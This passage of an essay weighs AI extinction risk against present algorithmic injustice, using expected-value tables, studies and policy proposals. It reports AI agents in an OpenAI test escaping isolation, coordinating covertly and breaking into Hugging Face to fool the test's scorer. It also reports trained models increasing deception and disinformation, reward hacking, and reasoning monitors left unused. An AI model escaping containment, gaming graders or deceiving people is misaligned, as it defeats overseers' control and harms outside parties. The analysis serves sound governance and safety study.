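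Neither Tegmark nor Hinton appears to have changed his mind. In October 2025 Tegmark explained the case for a ban on superintelligence in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). His institute has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America, which fits his call for cooperation, though an institute's endorsement isn't a personal statement. Hinton said in October 2026 that humanity would be "toast" unless developers made AI systems care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). In another interview that autumn he listed mass unemployment and a huge gap between rich and poor among the possible results of managing AI badly, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia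 dintre „nașii AI*.

### A sum that counts only people alive today

The priority argument is easier to judge with numbers, and it can be made without counting future generations. About 8.2 billion people are alive. Suppose a project would lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.99%. The expected number of lives saved is:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

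This is an average over possible outcomes. The project makes no difference in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and saves everybody in the remaining one.

Now suppose the same money would certainly help one million badly off people. If it saved all their lives, it would do more good than the extinction project, by 1,000,000 lives to 820,000. But most work against injustice gives each person something smaller, such as a fair hearing or a job. If each benefit is worth a tenth of a life, the total equals 100,000 lives, and the extinction project does more than eight times as much good.

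Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone badly off. Suppose that benefits to the worst-off tenth of humanity count three times as much, and that the million people all belong to that tenth. The justice project's total rises to 300,000. But extinction would kill the worst-off tenth too, so the extinction project's total rises from 820,000 to 984,000. The table shows what happens if the chance of success is ten times higher or lower.

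| Cut in extinction risk | Extinction project, equal weights | Justice project, equal weights | Extinction project, worst off count triple | Justice project, worst off count triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8,200,000 | 100,000 | 9,840,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 points | 820,000 | 100,000 | 984,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.001 points | 82,000 | 100,000 | 98,400 | 300,000 |

Tripling the weight given to the worst off doesn't change the winner in any row, but cutting the chance of success tenfold does. In the middle row, the worst off would have to count more than 41 times as much as everyone else for the justice project to win. If everyone counts equally, the two projects tie when the extinction project has about a 1 in 82,000 chance of saving humanity.

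The value of the benefit also matters, and people can investigate it by asking those who receive it, but nobody can observe an extinction that didn't happen. If the total risk from AI is 10%, a project has to remove a thousandth of it to cut it by 0.01 percentage points. If the total is 0.1%, the project has to remove a tenth, which is a lot to expect of a single project. Some projects might increase the risk, as Ngo suggested the safety movement may have done by speeding up AI. The comparison also favours the justice project, since programmes against injustice can fail too.

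This calculation counts extinction only as 8.2 billion deaths and ignores its irreversibility. Including people not yet born would give a very different answer. If 82 billion future people counted equally, the extinction project's figure in the bottom row would rise from 82,000 to 902,000, and the project would come out ahead in every row of the table. With trillions of future people, it would come out ahead even with a minute chance of success.

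### Certain harms and conjectured ones

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this multiplication a main target of *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates the effects of automated systems, mostly in Europe. They take long-term risks seriously but object when longtermists let the far future dominate decisions. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance by an almost infinite number of descendants makes every present concern look unimportant, including respect for human rights.

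Loi and colleagues call the numbers in such arguments false precision. People can find the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but nobody can repeat the arrival of superintelligence, so estimates of its dangers come from expert opinion. Defenders of the anti-oppressive view can point to harms that have already happened. AI Now Institute's *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon* mentions people who wrongly lost health-care coverage or stayed in custody because of algorithms. The Rolling Stone article describes an older Black woman in Los Angeles, whom it calls Mellow, who couldn't get housing because of her score on a "vulnerability index". Several appeals failed, and she got a place only after she cornered a city official at a public event.

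Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has made a similar objection for very different reasons. In 2026 he said Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction in the coming decades had no basis in science or research, Ajker Patrika reported in Bengali. Hinton answered that he was only trying to convey that the danger was serious, and that people wouldn't get on a bus if they heard it had a 10% chance of crashing.

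That is a fair reply to someone who wants to ignore the risk until it can be measured exactly, but it doesn't help much with setting priorities. Hinton's figure describes the total danger, whereas the choice between two projects depends on how much one of them would reduce that danger, and estimates of the reduction could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. A passenger also loses little by waiting for the next bus, whereas money spent on preventing extinction is no longer available to Mellow.

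Some harms that were conjectural in 2023 have also since occurred. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. This was far less serious than human extinction, but critics can no longer describe AI systems slipping out of their developers' control as pure speculation.

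### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

News coverage of the Hugging Face break-in quickly became a story about a rogue machine, with the BBC writing of "out-of-control AI". In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) say they think this story hid more than it revealed. People had set up the experiment, and an independent investigation listed several of their design decisions that contributed to the break-in, although it treated governance as outside its scope. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment using the internet in May. Domino and Weedon argue that when people see risk as something inside a model, they leave it to the company's technical experts, and questions about rights and accountability get pushed aside.

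Domino and Weedon see the same pattern in the US government's intervention over two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and get help with cyberattacks. Anthropic disputed this but suspended access after an export control order, which the government later lifted. They point out that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence for its decision, but public discussion focused on what the models could do.

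They argue more broadly that a seemingly objective list of risks results from human choices about what to name, measure and address. Calling something a catastrophe is therefore partly a value judgement. Suppose a flawed medical system shortened the lives of 40 million people in one ethnic group by a year each. That would be as much lost life as 500,000 deaths at birth in a population that lives to 80. A company that counts only sudden events with many deaths as catastrophes would leave it out. Loi and colleagues add that extinction deceptively appears neutral because almost everyone agrees that it would be bad. Concentrating on it lets people avoid subjects on which voters disagree.

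This is a good argument against treating a company's list of catastrophes as a scientific discovery. It is a much weaker argument against putting extinction first, because extinction would be a catastrophe under almost any set of values, including those of the people who feel that their suffering is missing from the list. Domino and Weedon's example also suggests that accountability is compatible with preventing disasters, since someone who fears extinction would want to know why OpenAI didn't act effectively on what its team noticed in May.

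Loi and colleagues suspect that companies prefer to discuss extinction because it doesn't threaten their business. Profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. They also think that talk of superintelligence presents it as inevitable, so that citizens debate how to align it instead of whether they want it. Both criticisms fit an executive who promises superintelligence and funds some safety research, but not Tegmark's proposal for a ban. A ban would destroy the main business plan of several companies, and it only makes sense if people can choose not to build superintelligence.

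### Duties that totals can't outweigh

The most fundamental disagreement is about whether to add up benefits in this way at all. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues report the criticism that effective altruism is utilitarian at its core and so conflicts with movements that take the standpoint of the oppressed seriously. They accept that the trillions of people who may live in the future matter, but insist that "ethics is about more than doing the math". They would first ensure that people alive now can lead minimally good lives.

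Loi and colleagues base a similar objection on rights. On the view they have in mind, a right limits what anyone may do to a person, and greater benefits to other people don't justify an exception. A police force that knows its face-recognition software leads to false arrests has to stop using it that way, even if the money needed to fix it could do more good elsewhere. Donating that money to alignment research would not excuse the police.

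The objection is strong against whoever is violating the right, but weaker as advice for a donor who has harmed neither group and can help only one. If she funds alignment research, she leaves some victims of false arrest without a lawyer, but she didn't arrest them. She might still have a duty to help them, especially if she has profited from the system that harms them. She then has to compare that duty with others, which is hard to do without considering how many people each choice would affect.

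Rights can also support the other side. A company that builds a system with even a small chance of killing everybody is risking 8.2 billion people's lives without their consent. Someone who cares about rights could demand that it stop without calculating the expected number of deaths. The people exposed to such a reckless experiment would have much the same complaint as people wrongly flagged by an algorithm, which is that somebody with power over them took a risk with their lives without asking.

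For this reason Loi and colleagues go too far in saying that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist frameworks dominate. They are right that someone who gives overwhelming value to low-probability effects on future generations can't easily treat present harms as comparably important. But many people worry about extinction because they don't want to die, and in the table above their reasoning favours the justice project when the chance of preventing extinction is low enough.

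### Whether warnings about extinction divert attention

People could pursue both aims if work on one did not interfere with the other. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises the editorial as dismissive and asks why people shouldn't care about both. Jecker and colleagues in effect reply that caring about both is psychologically difficult, asking why anyone facing a robot apocalypse would worry about a biased algorithm.

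Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

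Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second they instead rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be, and in the third they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability of causing existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower its perceived capability of causing immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. That rise fits the claim in the blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. In the third experiment the rise was only 0.12, too small to be reliable after correction for the large number of hypotheses.

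One result suggests that extinction headlines do distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more accurate than the flat claim in their title that there is no distraction.

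In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Warnings about extinction may also fail to hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

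The experiments can't settle the whole dispute. Reading five headlines once is different from years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with limited time has to choose whom to meet. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the questions about public agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

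*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise, including the institutional claim that leaders now write laws for future AI at the expense of present problems, and finds it largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown alongside discussion of extinction. Ethics also kept a steady share of conference papers while the share on safety rose. But a steady share doesn't rule out distraction, because attention to present harms might have grown faster without the extinction debate.

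Some of the best-known losses in AI ethics seem to have had little to do with fear of superintelligence. Gebru's job at Google ended in 2020; she says she was fired, and Google says she resigned. Twitter lost its ethics team, which had found that the site's image-cropping software favoured white women's faces, after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Both events came before the extinction warnings of 2023.

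### Whether those warnings divert money

Jecker and colleagues say that talk of catastrophe steers investors towards philosophers who study existential threats. Citing a 2023 forum post, Loi and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Karnofsky co-founded, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They don't give a comparable total for work on discrimination, labour or surveillance. Even if that total were much smaller, the gap wouldn't show that money had moved from one cause to the other. A donor who is frightened of superintelligence might otherwise have given to malaria prevention, or kept the money.

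Their evidence on staff is weaker. They judge from job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 that the companies were hiring more for research on speculative scenarios than for research on effects on society. Advertisements from a single moment can reveal little about how many people the companies already employ, and they cannot show what the companies would have done without the fear of extinction.

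Their best example of influence comes from the United States Senate, where a fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser, Max Katz, in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, including a year of expert forums. Katz's position gave funders of extinction research a way to be heard that Mellow didn't have. But to show that this diverted attention from other subjects, someone would have to find out what Katz advised and which subjects got less time in the forums as a result.

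Grant records would better show what happened to the money. Researchers could check whether foundations that funded work on algorithmic discrimination before 2023 cut that funding when they began to fund work on extinction. If most of the new money for extinction work came from donors who had never supported work on discrimination, the two causes would be competing much less than their advocates suppose.

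## Would reducing oppression make advanced AI less dangerous?

According to the anti-oppressive view, shifting power to the people whom AI harms would also make the gravest disasters less likely. If so, a single programme could work against both injustice and catastrophe, and the two causes would compete much less for money. The claim that it would prevent disasters is the last and least secure step in the view's causal chain. Someone can believe that the families in the Dutch benefits scandal deserved a veto and still doubt that it would have made a highly capable AI system any easier to control.

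### One race behind both kinds of harm

The best case for the claim is that present harms and catastrophic risks have a common cause. A few companies race to release the most capable models, and hardly anyone outside them can stop a release. Suppose one of these companies sells a model that screens job applicants and uses a more advanced one to write its own software. When a rival announces a launch, the managers cut a month of testing to a week. They drop the interviews with rejected applicants and the tests of whether the advanced model hides its mistakes. Some applicants may miss out on jobs as a result, and people with no connection to the company face a slightly higher risk of disaster, though none of them had a say in the schedule.

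If this is right, it doesn't matter much whether today's models are overrated text generators or nearly superintelligent systems. Either way, the same managers decide how much risk other people face, so campaigners who disagree about the technology could still want the same limits on the companies.

Some people close to the industry agree about the race. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls unilaterally.

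Companies could still be responsible for harms that no single company intends. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which studies injustice in the standard tests for AI models, uses the political theorist Maeve McKeown's refinement of Young's theory. McKeown calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but don't, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. She holds them morally responsible in both cases. *The Benchmark Trap* classifies the injustices in AI testing as avoidable. The race is probably avoidable too, though a single company can leave the race more easily than end it.

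Competition may also affect what models learn. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the two writing models on the winning messages, tested them on new products, candidates and news stories, and used a separate model to check for harmful content.

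After training, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%. The share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to at most 2.60%. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. In 520 of 925 comparisons, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's.

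The experiment shows how a commercial incentive could train a habit of deception into a model, but the models were small and most of the audience was artificial. More deception also did not always bring more success. With one training method, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its success with customers hardly improved.

Even if two harms have the same cause, reducing one may not reduce the other. Smoking stains the fingers and damages the lungs, but scrubbing the fingers does nothing for the lungs. Removing bias from a hiring model could likewise leave the cause in place, in which case only a change in how companies make decisions would reduce both dangers. The two dangers also share less of a cause than the argument suggests. The Dutch authorities were not an AI company and were not racing anyone. Their risk assessments resemble a reckless model release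 only in that the people in charge didn't have to answer to the people at risk.

### AI that does what an unjust society wants

A stronger claim is that AI aligned to an unjust society is unsafe even if it works as intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI systems might magnify existing legal biases as well as mirror them. Suppose the law lets landlords evict tenants for almost any reason. If each eviction takes a lawyer several days, most landlords won't bother. Software that files every permitted eviction overnight would make the same law far harsher. Replacing clerks with obedient software also removes people who could hesitate or refuse, which is part of what makes AI-enabled coups possible.

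Asking people what they want may not solve the problem. *Justice After Identity* (2026) points out, in line with Zhang and Lu, that preferences may have adapted to oppressive conditions. A woman who grew up where nobody like her became an engineer may honestly tell a careers chatbot that engineering doesn't interest her. If developers train the next chatbot on thousands of such answers, it may stop suggesting engineering to her daughters.

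Injustice could become a catastrophe if it can't be undone. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) treats algorithmic bias as one form of a wider danger that technology will lock in a particular set of values. If the slave-owning states of 1800 had used perfectly obedient AI to run their plantations, courts and police, abolition might never have come. A permanent slave society would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

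It is harder to say what the AI should do instead. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* holds that a robustly aligned system would clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination, but it also sees many risks in designing systems that select which laws to follow. A system that overrides its operators whenever it classes their orders as unjust would also override them when it misjudged an order. A safer system would refuse such orders without otherwise resisting its operators. If a model declines to draw up a list of people to deport, its operators know that it has refused and can argue about it, whereas they have lost control of a model that secretly changes the names on the list.

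### Misalignment in a fair society

The best objection to the causal claim is that a fair society could still build a misaligned system, because misalignment comes from how developers train AI. They can't write down everything they want, so they reward something they can measure, such as a score. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, including cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example in which developers wanted an agent to finish a boat race, but it learnt to go in circles collecting the same targets.

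Oppression doesn't explain the boat's behavior. A workers' cooperative with an elected board could have consulted everyone in the country, used the same reward and got the same result. Even if citizens agreed unanimously on a goal for a far more capable system, it might still pursue a different one.

Defenders of the anti-oppressive view can reply that people choose the reward and decide whether to continue once the boat starts circling. El and Zou's models learnt to mislead because their training rewarded them for winning customers and votes, which is what a company or a campaign would pay for. However, a just society would presumably still have shops and elections, and in the election task the training led to more disinformation even though every member of the simulated audience had an equal vote.

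Injustice is therefore not necessary for misalignment. It could still make misalignment more likely, or make people slower to notice it.

### Just and unjust societies, aligned and misaligned AI

Part of the dispute is about the word "aligned". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes "task reliability", which concerns the AI system as a technical object, from "social judiciousness", which concerns the wider social good and includes the relations around the system. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses a broad definition, under which unfairness to society can by itself make an assistant misaligned. An AI system that served an unjust society well would then often count as misaligned, so the causal claim would be partly true by definition. The table therefore uses "aligned" only in the narrow sense of pursuing intended goals.

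| Society | AI | What defenders of the anti-oppressive view expect | What sceptics expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just | Aligned | Wide benefits, and people can correct mistakes | Wide benefits, though some individuals misuse AI |
| Unjust | Aligned | Harsher injustice, perhaps permanent | Serious injustice, but survivors can still reform it |
| Just | Misaligned | Rare, because people outside the company can stop a dangerous system early | Catastrophe remains possible, because fairness doesn't fix training |
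| Unjust | Misaligned | The likeliest disaster, with the poorest people harmed first | Catastrophe for everyone, whoever held power before |

The two sides largely agree about a just society with aligned AI, and both fear an unjust society with misaligned AI. They disagree about how bad aligned AI would be in an unjust society. Sceptics may worry too little about this, because reform could become impossible if AI did all the work that rulers now need people to do.

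The causal claim depends mostly on how often a just society would end up with misaligned AI. Defenders don't have to show that it never would. If 10 in 100 unjust societies and 6 in 100 just ones would lose control of their AI, justice would be a valuable safety measure. But a just society could still be reckless if, for example, its citizens voted by a large majority to train a risky system in the hope of curing their children's diseases.

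No just society with highly capable AI exists, so researchers would have to look for smaller comparisons, such as whether developers under stronger outside checks have fewer or milder accidents.

### What happens to the total risk

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from misalignment and a 10% chance that some group of people uses AI to seize power permanently. If at most one of the two can happen, the total risk is 20%.

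If spreading power more widely halved the chance of a seizure but had no effect on misalignment, the total would fall to 10% + 5% = 15%. Halving both risks would halve the total, to 5% + 5% = 10%. Even if seizures of power became impossible, the 10% from misalignment would remain.

Spreading power could also raise or lower the risk of misalignment. The table assumes that the chance of a seizure of power has already fallen to 5%.

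| Effect on misalignment | Risk from misalignment | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 5% | 10% |
| Cut by a fifth | 8% | 13% |
| None | 10% | 15% |
| Raised by a fifth | 12% | 17% |
| Raised by half | 15% | 20% |

An increase is possible because one way to spread power is to let many more organisations train powerful models, and each could make a mistake. In the bottom row, this increase cancels the whole benefit. The assumption that the two disasters exclude each other affects the total much less. If they were independent, the total would start at 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% and fall to 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%.

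Someone who cares only about catastrophe should still welcome a fall in its probability from 20% to 15%. So even if the objection about training is entirely correct, it only limits what the anti-oppressive strategy can achieve by itself. The calculation also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which a wider spread of power might reduce.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a chance to check these arguments against a real loss of control. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and it intended the AI agents to work separately and offline. Instead, the agents found a way to exchange messages and broke into both Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own systems.

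OpenAI investigated, as did METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

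Several of the causes were technical. During training, the main model had increasingly tampered with its surroundings to complete tasks, and the training had reinforced this. The agents also rarely gave up. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI thinks the messaging came from training that teaches agents to work together. The software that should have kept the agents isolated also had previously unknown flaws. These causes fit the objection about the boat, because none of them depends on who owned the company or how it treated the poor.

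Gaps in oversight also contributed. OpenAI ran this test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

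People had missed warnings as well. The OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised internet use in May had also seen an agent using the message board. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI found out three days later that its own agents were responsible.

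There is less evidence about commercial incentives. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, calls the break-in a foreseeable governance failure and argues that companies with a commercial reason to hurry shouldn't set their own safety standards. He wrote this before the investigations came out, and OpenAI's account doesn't attribute any particular decision to pressure from a rival. That omission is only weak evidence against commercial pressure, because OpenAI was describing its own conduct and METR's remit excluded how the company had handled the incident. Anthropic and Meta soon reported that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, which could reflect competition between the companies or similar training methods.

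Together, the reports suggest that training produced the tendency to cheat and that poor oversight let the cheating reach another company. Better oversight would probably have prevented this break-in, which supports the common-cause argument, but it might not stop a system good at hiding its reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators that researchers had already seen reasoning in one OpenAI model that people couldn't fully understand, and that they had no reliable solution.

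The incident supports the anti-oppressive view less well in another respect, because the main victim was hardly an oppressed group. The victim had no say in OpenAI's decisions, but it was a company that Nvidia was buying for nearly $13 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

### Changes that could reduce both risks

A change that halved the total risk would have to affect how developers train and test their models. Slowing the race between developers is the most direct candidate, because it would give researchers more time to find problems such as those at OpenAI. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release and held back its largest planned run, at what it called significant cost. So a leading company can slow down, but OpenAI did so after the damage and could decide by itself when to resume.

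The usual argument against slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst both raised it at a hearing in September. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which controls the internet so tightly would let rogue agents operate freely. He may be right, but two governments can both keep tight control of their AI systems and still race each other. Even two perfectly fair countries might race if they distrusted each other.

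Whistleblower protection helps when employees know about a danger that their managers want to keep quiet. It could expose a biased hiring model, a hidden test failure or a plan to seize power. It would have been less useful in July, since OpenAI describes staff failing to pass on or understand warnings, not managers silencing an employee. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) calls for a culture in which employees can raise concerns before a crisis, and for clear responsibility for responding, which might have made the difference in May.

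Outside oversight addresses the failures in July more directly, provided the overseers don't depend on the company's goodwill. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment apart from free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings. By Agnew and colleagues' test, this remedy needs the consent of the company it is meant to check.

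METR has since called for fuller investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Compulsory reporting would help too, since many incidents may never become public, as Senator Andy Kim fears. OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory national rules with independent assessments and incident reports, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

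Liability would make companies pay for harm they now leave to others. Senator Josh Hawley summed up the idea at the hearing as "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thinks laws on negligence, defective products and unfair practices may already apply. For injuries, deaths and damage to critical infrastructure, he asked lawmakers to consider strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Strict liability for those harms would not help a rejected job applicant. No court could award damages after human extinction, so liability could prevent the worst disasters only by making companies more careful about smaller ones.

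Each of these changes would make AI companies answer to somebody else, but a country could adopt all four and remain deeply unequal. A regulator staffed by former intelligence officers might be excellent at checking whether models can escape without ever examining a hiring model. Defenders of the anti-oppressive view can fairly say that present harms would then continue. For misalignment, though, an overseer's independence and technical skill probably matter more than which social groups it represents. This evidence supports making AI companies more accountable, but it gives much less support to the idea that ending oppression in general would keep AI under control.

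### When the people disagree

Another reply to the anti-oppressive view is that "the people" want conflicting things, so moving power to them doesn't settle what AI should do. For example, three equally large groups that have all been treated badly by a benefits system might get to decide how its software handles a doubtful claim. The software can pay at once and check later, ask for documents, or pass the claim to a caseworker.

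- Families without savings want payment at once. Their next choice is a caseworker, and they like documents least.
- People who once had to repay money want a caseworker. They would accept a request for documents, but they dread payment at once.
- People whom caseworkers have humiliated want to send documents. Payment at once is their next choice, and a caseworker is their last.

Two of the three groups prefer immediate payment to a caseworker, two prefer a caseworker to documents, and two prefer documents to immediate payment. Whichever option the software chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable democratic conditions. *Justice After Identity* compares alignment to this problem and warns that a chatbot's single moderate answer can hide groups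 with incompatible values.

A fair procedure would let the three groups reach a decision. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that other sources of misalignment remain even when people agree on a procedure. It recommends building systems that people can contest and correct as their values change. In the example, the groups might choose caseworkers for a year and then vote again.

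Defenders can also point out that the conflict exists no matter who has power. If the three groups don't decide, an official or a software company will, probably without knowing why anyone dreads immediate payment. Few people of any background want AI agents to break into other people's computers or escape human control, so much of the work against misalignment can go ahead without agreement on deeper values.

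But people disagree about how much risk to accept. A patient with a fatal disease may want developers to hurry, while her healthy neighbour may want them to take another ten years. Both would be exposed to the same system, and giving them an equal say would not settle whether a developer should start the next training run.

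## Does the language of oppression win or lose political support?

An overseer needs legal authority to stop a company from releasing a model, and passing a law takes votes from people who agree on little else. In the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, attacks on those companies were popular with voters in 2026. There is much less reason to think that appeals on behalf of oppressed groups would win the same votes.

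### The case for a broad movement

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, won the 2025 New York mayoral election. His campaign manager (Maya Handa, according to WJBC) now advises Guardrails Alliance, a group that campaigns against politicians close to the AI industry. In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, a post on the forum LessWrong, themayadecline (2026) argues that AI safety is the same kind of fight against corporate power that unions and the populist left have always led.

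The argument is that any rule strong enough to make extinction meaningfully less likely, such as a pause, would also cost the companies money. They will therefore resist it, including Anthropic, whose reputation for caution may be a branding exercise. On this view, safety advocates should stop hoping for help from the companies and use the methods that have beaten corporations before. Laws against other harms, such as software denying people health benefits, would also help, because these harms leave society less able to withstand a catastrophe.

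A pause would lower AI companies' profits, but not every safety rule would. A big company can afford a testing requirement that would ruin a small rival, which may be one reason OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory rules.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reaches a similar conclusion from who attends protests. It estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 21 March 2026. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* counts 200 and calls it the largest AI safety protest in US history, since earlier ones had drawn about 25.

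Six months earlier, hundreds of people had come to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents. They opposed a data centre reportedly meant for Meta. More than a hundred spoke, and the meeting went on past two in the morning.

The comparison is a little unfair to the San Francisco protesters. Michaël Trazzi, their main organiser, said he hadn't tried to draw the largest possible crowd. He wanted a demand that Anthropic's staff could support, so he asked each company to commit to pausing if all the others did. But a 2025 poll by Seismic, which Transformer cites, found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety.

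Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that organisers put the most affected people at the centre "because those are the people that are going to fight the hardest." His reason is political strength, whereas Zhang and Lu would give exposed people more say because they bear the harm. McCoy's claim is only partly convincing. Transformer's examples of the most affected include content moderators in Nairobi, who can't vote in American elections. People with insecure jobs also often have little time for meetings. Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers to talk about AI risk, complains that people in the field rarely try anything without absolute proof that it will work, and nobody has such proof that a more diverse movement would pass more laws.

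Some social-justice campaigners now share the fear of superintelligence. In a September 2026 column for The Progressive, longtime members of such movements argue that AI could accelerate war, climate change, attacks on immigrants, inequality and authoritarianism. They also take seriously the tests in which AI agents broke into outside computers. They oppose any new computing capacity for training the largest models until the government has enforceable standards, and they want licences, outside inspections and legal liability for developers.

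Their column puts the common-cause argument into practice. Yet despite their background, the campaigners chose to present superintelligence as everybody's problem. They address people "of all political persuasions", and none of their demands gives a particular oppressed group a say over AI.

### Attacking companies and defending oppressed groups

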